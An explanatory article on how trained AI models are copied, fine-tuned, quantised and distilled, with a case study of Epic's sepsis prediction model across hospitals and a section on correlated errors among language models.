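# Copies of trained AI models: making them, tracing them and controlling how they are retrained

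## What a copy of a trained model is, and why copying is cheap

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a set of computer files that consist almost entirely of numbers. Anyone who has the files can copy them exactly, like a photograph or a spreadsheet, or change the numbers to produce a new model that behaves differently. Someone without the files can still imitate the model by training another one on its answers. A hospital chain may run one diagnostic model at every site, a company may adapt a published chatbot to its own trade, and a hobbyist may shrink a model to fit on a laptop. How much control the original developer has over such copying and changes depends on the kind of copy and on who has the files.

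### Weights, training and inference

The numbers in the files are the model's weights. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to compute a score for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the high-scoring tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, producing the answer one token at a time. Engineers call running a model "inference". Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights, so the files are identical even after a million conversations.

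Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. In pre-training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's scores with the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have raised that token's score. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It uses far less data, in the form of example answers and pairs of answers with one marked as better. At this stage, developers usually add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests.

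Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is an old model by now, but Meta published more about its making than most developers do. According to Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it has 405 billion weights, and its pre-training ran through 15.6 trillion tokens. A standard approximation, which *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies to a range of open models, puts the arithmetic of training at six operations per weight per token. Two of the six compute the prediction and four work out the corrections. For Llama this gives

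6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which agrees with the total that Meta reports.

Meta trained the 405B model on as many as 16,384 H100s, Nvidia processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, the information sheet that accompanies the files, lists 30.84 million processor-hours for the 405B model, or about 3,500 years on a single chip. Meta gives no price, but Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that a later model, xAI's Grok 4, took 246 million H100-hours and $490 million to train, or about $2 per H100-hour. At that rate, training the 405B model would have cost roughly $61 million. This estimate is crude because it uses another company's rate, but the comparison with copying needs only the order of magnitude.

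### What a copy costs

Meta's 405B model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A 10-gigabit line carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it can transfer the whole model in just under 11 minutes. Meta offers the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, as ordinary files, most of them between 3.5 and 4.8 gigabytes. The recipient doesn't have to repeat any of the training. Meta writes in its model card that because the weights are public, the energy use and emissions of training (8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the 405B model) "will not be incurred by others".

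Duplicating the weights is nearly free, but running the copy costs rather more than storing it, and the cost grows with use. Eight H100s in one machine have a total of 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for 810 gigabytes of weights, so Meta's engineers ran the two-byte version on 16 processors in two machines. The processors that trained the model could still hold about a thousand copies of it at once (16,384 divided by 16). Inference needs only the two operations per weight that compute the prediction, so a copy would have to process some 47 trillion tokens before it had done as much arithmetic as training did. But a popular service can process a lot of text. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024.

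### Four ways to get a second model

An exact copy of a trained model has the same weights as the original. A derivative starts from the weights of a parent model and changes them. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs. The last way to reproduce a model is to train a new one with the same recipe from a new random start.

| Way | What its maker needs | What it costs | What the original developer can still see or change |
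|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The weights | Storage and a file transfer | Everything if the developer runs the copy; otherwise nothing, short of legal action |
| Derivative | The weights, and usually new examples | From little more than rewriting the files to a cluster of processors | The same as for an exact copy |
| Distillation | The original's outputs | Generating the outputs, plus the new model's own training | The questions, if they pass through the developer's service |
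| Fresh training | The data, the code and the settings | The original training bill again | Only what the developer decides to publish beforehand |

**Fine-tuning and adapters.** The most common way to make a derivative that behaves differently is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and its main obstacle is memory. For each weight, the training program must store the weight itself, a correction to it and running records of past corrections. *LoRAFusion* (2025) puts the total at 16 bytes per weight in a typical set-up. At that rate, an 8-billion-weight model needs about 128 gigabytes, a figure that *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also gives, and Llama 3.1 405B needs about 6.5 terabytes, the entire memory of 81 H100s.

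Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. The weights of a language model sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and trains two thin ones, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. Take a square matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the width of Llama 3.1 405B. It holds 268 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold about 524,000 between them, 512 times fewer. To run the result, as *PLoRA* (2025) sets out, a program multiplies B by A, scales the product by a constant α and adds it to the original:

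W′ = W + αBA.

The small matrices are called the adapter. A developer can publish the adapter alone, for users who already have the parent model, or add it to the parent's weights and publish the complete set, which is as large as the parent's.

The saving is mostly in memory. The frozen weights need about two bytes each instead of 16, which brings Llama 3.1 405B down to roughly 0.8 terabytes plus the adapter. Engineers at Snowflake, a data company, report fine-tuning the 405B model on a single machine with eight H100s by combining LoRA with 8-bit weights and other ways of saving memory. LoRA saves less computation, because each training step still passes through the whole frozen model. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) includes a small comparison on a model of 0.6 billion weights. Adapters of two sizes reached the same stage of training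 with 0.95 and 0.85 times the computation of full fine-tuning, but needed more steps. The researchers ran each condition once, so the ratios are approximate.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, cites evidence that LoRA keeps a model closer to what it learned in pre-training, while full fine-tuning fits the new examples more tightly. Either method can make the model less accurate on earlier tasks, an effect known as forgetting, so a small adapter does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) studies the problem in a 3-billion-weight model where LoRA trained only about 0.3% as many weights as the model contains.

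**Merging and quantisation** need no training examples in their simplest forms. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them position by position. The models must share a layout and are usually derived from the same parent model. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits. At one byte per weight, Llama 3.1 405B shrinks to about 405 gigabytes, and Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Meta's explanation that its 8-bit version runs on one server. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a third-party repackaging, uses a format with a nominal two bits per weight and comes in four pieces that the user joins after downloading.

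Rounding off digits is often harmless, but it can cause faults that standard benchmarks miss. Meta's engineers found that an 8-bit version of the 405B model could match the two-byte version on these benchmarks and still occasionally produce a corrupted answer. They traced the fault to unusual tokens such as dates and capped the scaling factors responsible. To check the repair, they compared quality scores for 100,000 responses from each version and found them nearly the same.

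These techniques are easy to combine. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) adapted a model with LoRA and then stored its weights in four bits so that it would run on a smartphone without an internet connection. The parent model's developer has no technical way to know what such a model tells its users.

Derivatives make up a fair share of model downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's records up to August 2025, with detailed labels for 2,875 of the most popular models. Quantised models made up 12.2% of the 2025 downloads in that sample, models with adapter-type fine-tuning 8.8% and merged models 1.3%. The categories can overlap, and downloads are only a rough proxy for use. The paper also describes a growing layer of intermediaries who repackage other people's models. One of them, Unsloth,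 lists Meta's model as the parent of its version of Llama 3.1 8B in the "base_model" field. The uploader fills in that field, so its accuracy depends on the uploader.

A distilled model, or student, is trained to reproduce the outputs of another model, its teacher, and does not contain the teacher's weights. The outputs may be plain text, which any chatbot user can collect, or the scores for every possible next token, which carry more information. According to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), Meta trained the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 partly on such scores from the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. *ÜberWeb* estimates that training the small model took 5.4 × 10²² operations, about one seven-hundredth of the number for Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate excludes the computation used to run the teachers, and the student is weaker than either of them.

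Meta changed its licence with the Llama 3.1 release to let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models. Willison welcomed the change and said researchers had mostly been ignoring the old restriction. Meta could hardly have enforced that restriction by technical means, since anyone with the weights can generate outputs in private.

Training again from scratch on the same data, with the same code and settings, gives a model of similar ability but different weights, because the random starting weights differ and the order of the examples usually does too. Outsiders often cannot attempt this because they lack the training data. Meta has published the proportions of its training mix (about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, and the rest code and languages other than English), but its model card describes the text only as a new mix of publicly available online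 data. Such secrecy is now usual. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025.

At the rate above, a hundred sites that each trained a model of Llama's size from scratch would pay about $6 billion in total. So sites that train large models separately nearly always do it by fine-tuning copies of a common parent. Each site can realistically start from scratch only with a small model, such as one that predicts a single event from patient records.

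### Why one training run can serve many copies

Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of processors, while each running instance needs a few dozen. It argues that this difference leads to increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling a developer's computing power should more than double its output. The developer can run twice as many copies and also use twice as much computing power for training, which produces a better model that gets more done with each unit of inference.

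The formal version assumes two conditions. Let T be the computation spent on training, I the computation spent on inference and f(T, I) the output. First, for a given model, output is proportional to I, so twice as many copies do twice the work. Second, developers can trade training against inference. If T is divided by any factor x, output stays the same provided that I is multiplied by xᶜ, where c determines how much extra inference is needed to make up for less training. Setting x equal to T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × Tᶜ), which is proportional to I × Tᶜ by the first condition. Doubling both T and I therefore multiplies output by 2¹⁺ᶜ. Epoch estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both quadruples output.

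The tradeoff between training and inference holds only over a limited range, typically a few orders of magnitude, and Epoch accepts that the returns must eventually stop increasing. Epoch also leaves out the fall in prices that a large increase in AI output might cause. Its main assumption is that output grows in proportion to the number of copies. This seems about right for translating a million unrelated documents, but it is much less plausible when the copies must agree on a single decision, or when they share the same errors, so that a thousand copies add little to the judgement of one. Epoch itself lists proportional output among the unrealistic features of its simplified model of an AI economy. The argument gives a good reason to expect many copies of few models, but it does not establish how much each additional copy would add.

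### Hosted and open-weight release

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls or contracts for, and users reach it only through a service. There may be thousands of copies, but the developer makes them all. It can record requests, suspend an account, correct a fault for all users at once or retire the model. Some developers also offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies examples and the developer keeps the resulting weights. Users of a hosted model cannot inspect the weights or keep an old version that suited them.

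Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The definition of open source that Longpre and colleagues use is stricter, because it also requires detailed information about the training data. Meta asks people to share contact details and accept a licence before they download Llama. The licence lets them copy and modify the model free of charge, with some conditions, and makes them the owners of their modifications. After the download, Meta has legal but not technical influence over the copy. It can publish a better version, but it cannot correct copies that others hold or see what they do with them. Taking the files off Hugging Face would slow new downloads but would not affect existing copies.

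A cloud company may also run an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, as a paid service. The cloud company, not Meta, then has the controls that a developer has over a hosted model.

### Why identical weights can behave differently

Two exact copies of a model have the same weights but can give different answers to the same question. One reason is that they may have been given different instructions. Whoever deploys a language model normally puts a hidden text, the system prompt, before the user's words, and the model continues from both. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on what counts as an individual AI, gives the example of a prompt that presents the exchange as a conversation between a wise fairy-tale squirrel and a young hero instead of one between a user and a helpful assistant. With that prompt, the same weights produce a quite different character. Earlier turns of the conversation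 and any documents supplied with the question have a similar effect.

Chance is another reason. The program that picks each token usually draws it at random, using probabilities it computes from the model's scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring tokens. If one token scores one point higher than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, the value in the sample requests on Llama's Hugging Face page. A different draw early in an answer changes everything the model computes afterwards.

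The software around a model also affects how it behaves. Meta distributes a separate filter, Llama Guard 3, which checks requests and responses for harmful content. In Meta's tests on English text, filtering both requests and responses cut the 405B model's violations of its safety rules by 86% and roughly doubled its refusals of harmless requests, without any change to the weights. Anyone who downloads Llama can choose whether to install the filter. A test of the weights alone is therefore weak evidence of how a particular installation will behave, and results from one installation may not hold for another.

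Cheap copying raises two practical questions. The first is whether to run many copies of one model, which will behave the same way and share the same faults, or to pay to train separate models that might better suit each place they are used. The second is who controls what a copy becomes once people other than the developer can retrain its weights or train another model on its answers.

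## One sepsis model for hundreds of hospitals, then one trained at each

American hospitals first used a commercial sepsis alarm as one model copied everywhere, and later as a model that each hospital system trains on its own patients. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Epic Systems supplies the alarm as part of its electronic health record software, which runs in more than half of US hospitals. Every 15 minutes the program computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and it alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

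### One formula for every hospital

Epic released version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which is far simpler than a language model. It multiplies each item in the patient's record by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a score. The coefficients are the model's weights, and the penalty discourages extreme values for them during training. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then ran exact copies of it, regardless of which patients they treated.

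Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the copy at their own hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They analysed its scores for 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose the scores are 9, 5 and 3 for three patients who develop sepsis, and 7, 4, 2 and 1 for four who don't. There are 12 ways to pair a patient from the first group with one from the second, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in nine of them, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

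AUROC doesn't depend on where a hospital sets the threshold, but the number of alerts does. With a threshold of 5, the seven patients above produce three alerts, two of them for patients with sepsis. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, here two thirds. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the alarm catches, also two thirds here.

About 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations in the Michigan data involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the alarm flagged 181 of the 1,000, but only 22 of those involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed the other 44 sepsis cases, or two thirds of the total. Doctors had already spotted many of the patients it did catch. Only 7% of all sepsis patients were flagged by the alarm and had not received timely antibiotics.

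### Why the results differed from Epic's, and between hospitals

Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from differences in how performance was measured, not from copying. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that billing practices vary between hospitals and that clinicians miss some cases. His team used a definition closer to those federal agencies use, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms.

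Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning that organisations need to do before deployment. This defence is fair for the threshold, which a hospital can choose, but weaker for the coefficients, which were the same everywhere.

The model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were taken. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes later work by Michigan researchers, in which the same model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they used scores from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 47% when they used only scores from before treatment began. Doctors who suspect sepsis order tests and antibiotics, and version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors'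 existing suspicions.

Performance also varied with the patients each hospital treated. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises an analysis of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Version 1 did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple simultaneous illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illnesses in very sick patients. If they are right, a hospital with such patients will get poorer results from almost any model, including one trained on its own records.

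### Version 2: a new design, tuned at each site

Epic released version 2 in 2022 with a different algorithm, gradient-boosted trees. The model is a long series of small decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a few yes-or-no tests on their records. Training adds one tree at a time and fits it to the errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also replaced billing codes as the target with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires signs of both infection and organ dysfunction. It told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed version 1. In corporate documents that the news site STAT obtained and described in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommends that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it on patients.

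Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe local training at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine acute care hospitals in the northeastern US. Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospital group's staff matched each input to the right field in their own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Other researchers describe local training as updating the parameters of Epic's general version, which would make each local model a derivative. Dutta and colleagues' description is closer to training a new model to Epic's specification. Either method gives the site weights that no other site has.

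*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of version 2. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on. Version 1 kept running silently so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. They set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

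| Version 2 after local tuning | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

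Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 at these sites and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. It also depended less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, has the highest AUROC in the table but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth. Out of 1,000 MetroHealth encounters, 18 involve sepsis, so catching 60% of them means about 11 correct alerts and roughly 40 false ones. Catching 60% of the cases in 1,000 Oregon encounters means 38 correct alerts and about 110 false ones. Oregon's staff therefore get more than twice as many false alerts, even though a larger share of their alerts is correct.

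The different thresholds make it hard to copy one hospital's settings to another. Epic suggests 25 as a starting point. At Michigan, the threshold that catches 60% of cases is 14, so an alarm set at 25 would catch fewer. At Emory that threshold is 37, so an alarm set at 25 would catch more than 60% but give staff more false alerts to deal with. The score is not a probability, and a score of 25 can mean quite different levels of risk in two hospitals.

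The gap in AUROC between the best and worst sites shrank from 0.19 with version 1 to 0.10 with version 2. The two lowest AUROCs came from the sites that consist only of a large referral hospital for complex cases, which is consistent with the nine-hospital study. Laboratory speed may also contribute to the differences between sites. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, so on Epic's advice the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a count from the AUROCs above. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Faster blood counts would help them more than retraining the model.

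Even the improved model produces a lot of false alarms. When it is used to predict sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff have to review or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every correct one. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

### One model under three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues scored a single model, their locally trained version 2, against three definitions of sepsis. They ran it silently for five and a half months in 2024, over 198,494 encounters. Besides Sepsis-3, they used SEP-1, which the federal government uses to judge hospital quality, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for counting cases.

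The AUROC was 0.94 under SEP-1, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the Adult Sepsis Event. The patients and their scores were the same under all three definitions, yet this spread of 0.09 is nearly as large as the spread between Wong and colleagues' four health systems. The definitions rank differently by positive predictive value. Sepsis-3 counted 5,832 cases and SEP-1 only 2,366, so an alert was more likely to be right under Sepsis-3. At a threshold of 9, the positive predictive value was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, and Dutta and colleagues report about 6% to 7% under the other two definitions.

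AUROCs from two hospitals are therefore hard to compare unless both hospitals used the same definition of sepsis. This problem affects most of the published evidence on sepsis models, including the 2021 comparison of Epic's figures with Michigan's.

### How much did local training contribute?

The improvement from version 1 to version 2 may not be due to training at each site. Epic also changed the algorithm, the inputs and the target, and any of these changes could have raised the scores without local data.

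The comparison also favoured version 2 in two ways. First, the researchers judged both versions by Sepsis-3, which only version 2 had been trained on. Second, clinicians were seeing version 2's alerts, which may have prompted them to order cultures and antibiotics. The researchers identified sepsis partly by these orders, so some alerts could have led to patients being counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, but they found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

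A fair test would run the general and local forms of version 2 on the same patients. Wong and colleagues could not do this because all four sites had tuned the model. The nearest substitute comes from Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's general version there without local training. Over 31,951 hospitalisations, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and, at a threshold of 25, a positive predictive value of 14.5%. Both figures fall within the range for the four tuned sites. The alerts were silent, so they could not have influenced the doctors.

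This suggests that much of the gain came from the redesign, but the evidence is indirect. Tufts has different patients, the researchers identified organ dysfunction with a simpler score, and there is no version 1 result for the same hospitalisations. Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would improve the model at Tufts.

Another of Tuttle and colleagues' results seems to support the opposite conclusion. They calculated the 0.86 from each patient's highest score, in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and over the entire stay for everyone else. When they instead assessed the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one. At Mass General Brigham, the locally trained model had an AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon.

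Most of that difference could come from how the two studies calculated AUROC. Tuttle and colleagues started two hours after admission, calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so they compared patients who had been in hospital for equally long. Dutta and colleagues pooled predictions from all stages of the stay into one figure. Sepsis usually appears early and scores are highest early (at Tufts, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, against 1.7% to 2.9% later), so a model does well on a pooled figure partly by separating new arrivals from patients who have been there for days. The gap between 0.62 and 0.84 is weak evidence about local training until someone applies the same method to both forms of the model.

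Some direct evidence shows that local data can help. Moor and colleagues found that other sepsis models had an AUROC of 0.84 at the hospitals that supplied their training data and 0.76 elsewhere. Fine-tuning on a small set of records from the new hospital recovered part of the loss. Epic's model would probably benefit from the same fine-tuning, but nobody has yet published an estimate of how much.

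### A model that travelled without retraining

Sepsis Watch, which Duke University developed for its own hospital in North Carolina, is a counterexample. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's readings in sequence and carries a summary from each step to the next. Duke trained it on records from October 2014 to December 2015 and has used it in routine care since November 2018.

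In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues applied the model, without retraining it, to 205,005 encounters in 2020 and 2021 at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, compared with 0.882 and 0.943 in two earlier tests at Duke. The model performed about as well in another state, at a different type of hospital, five years after its training data and during the Covid-19 pandemic.

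The test was easier than the ones Epic's model faced. It covered only the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, where Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's model performed best (an eight-hour AUROC of 0.90, against 0.76 in intensive care). Valan and colleagues used Duke's own definition of sepsis, which is closer to SEP-1 than to Sepsis-3, and SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC at Mass General Brigham. The four departments belong to one health system, the analysis was retrospective and Duke staff carried out much of it. The result shows that a sepsis model can keep its accuracy in a new health system without being trained on any of that system's data, but it does not show that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model.

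The alert threshold still had to be set locally. When the researchers set it at each site so that 20% of alerts would be right, the model caught 76% of sepsis cases at the main Akron emergency department but only 27% at a standalone department in Green, which had the highest AUROC of the four. Choosing a threshold takes much less work than retraining, since a hospital needs only a few months of scores recorded without alerting staff and a record of which patients developed sepsis. It may be sensible for many hospitals to start with a shared model and a local threshold, then retrain only if a side-by-side test shows a worthwhile gain.

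### What local training costs

Valan and colleagues point out that local tuning takes expertise, staff and computing equipment. Checking the results probably takes more. When Michigan found poor results with version 1 in 2021, every other hospital using it had reason to check its own, because the coefficients were the same. With version 2, a fault in one locally trained model may or may not exist in another. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. Each of the 95 may need a separate validation.

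Small hospitals will struggle to do this alone. A hospital needs roughly 370 sepsis cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 cases combined in five and a half months. At that rate, they would need about 20 months to test one model, even using both hospitals' cases, and by then their patients or laboratory practices might have changed. They can share a model with seven larger hospitals in the same group, but an independent rural hospital cannot. Wong and colleagues (2026) note that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them locally.

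Retraining gets harder once the model is in use. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the hospital's records show a high-risk patient who never developed it. A model trained on those records could learn to give the next such patient a lower score. The Duke team raises this problem in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* and leaves the solution to future research. Mass General Brigham avoided it the first time by training on records from before it ran the new model. Its second round of training will be harder if clinicians have started acting on the alerts.

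The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some medical software as devices, has a procedure that can accommodate local retraining. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without another submission. These changes may differ from one site to another. In its December 2024 final guidance on such plans for AI software, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol has to cover the data, the retraining method, the performance tests and how updates reach users.

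Under the plan, a sepsis model's vendor would have to specify, before any hospital retrained the model, what data the hospital needed and how well the new version must perform. Each hospital's version would still have to be tested, but the hospital could not choose the pass mark after seeing the results. Such plans cover only devices that go through FDA review. Neither Wong and colleagues (2026) nor Dutta and colleagues mention an FDA authorisation for Epic's model, and both leave hospitals to validate their own versions.

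## Whether copies fail together: shared errors and shared corrections

When hundreds of hospitals run one sepsis model, or thousands of companies run one chatbot, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region planted with one crop. Similarly, a fault in a copied model is present in every copy. Training the models separately avoids this, but each training run can introduce new faults.

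### Ten copies or ten separate models

Suppose that training a certain kind of model leaves a serious hidden fault 5% of the time. If ten organisations run copies of one such model, there is a 5% chance that all ten copies are faulty and a 95% chance that none is. If each organisation trains its own model and the faults arise independently, the chance that at least one model is faulty is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

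and the chance that all ten are is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The average number of faulty models is the same in both cases, namely half a model. Separate training spreads the faults out but does not make them rarer.

Whether copies or independent models are safer depends on how many faulty models it takes to do the harm. If the fault is that a model will give out instructions for a weapon, one faulty model is enough, because people who want the instructions will look for it. Copies are then safer, because the chance that at least one of the ten models is faulty is 5% for copies and 40% for independent models. If the ten models vote on a decision, a majority must be faulty to do the harm. Independent models are then safer, since the chance that six or more are faulty is about three in a million, compared with 5% for copies.

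The 5% may also differ between the two cases. Ten organisations that share one model can spend their whole testing budget on it, and a fault that one finds is a warning to the rest, as Michigan's results were for other users of Epic's first sepsis model.

The calculation for separate models depends heavily on their faults being independent. Suppose a shared cause, such as a mistake in data that all ten organisations use, makes all ten models faulty 4% of the time, and independent causes bring each model's total risk to 5%. The chance that all ten are faulty is then about 4%, and the chance that at least one is faulty is about 14%. The organisations have paid for ten training runs, but their risk of failing together is almost as high as the 5% they would face if they all used copies of one model.

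This matters for companies that use several AI agents to check each other's work. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on such systems, points out that when agents share a blind spot, a failure looks like unanimous agreement. A supervisor who treats agreement as a sign of reliability will be most confident when all the agents have made the same mistake.

### Separately trained models often make the same mistakes

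In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, using answers from more than 350 of them. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and harder questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

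Some of these models are related. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. One of them appears to be an extension of the other that can also process images. But a model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models.

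The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models contributes to its agreement. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 13.5. Accuracy mattered less on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the same increase added 5 points, a shared company added 6.6 and a shared architecture added 7.6. A customer who buys a second opinion from a rival company may therefore get less independence than expected, especially if both models are among the best available.

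Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasting. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from three different companies, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If three forecasts have errors of equal size and a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

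(1 + 2ρ) / 3.

If three models' errors are independent and have equal variance, averaging their answers reduces the error variance by 67% compared with using one model. If the correlation between each pair of models' errors is ρ = 0.77, averaging reduces it by only 15%.

But part of that correlation is unavoidable. If three forecasters all sensibly give an event a 50% chance and it happens, their errors are identical even though none has made a mistake. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. The models are also at least two years old, as are most of those in Kim and colleagues' data, so neither set of figures describes the systems now on sale.

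Whether another training run helps depends on where the error comes from. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors due to the training data from errors due to chance during training, such as the random starting weights. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small group whose qualifications look unusual. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Ten models trained on a sample that misses the group have no evidence about it, and all ten may reject its members. A sample of 5,000 would miss the group only 0.7% of the time, so more data would help, but more training runs on the same data would not.

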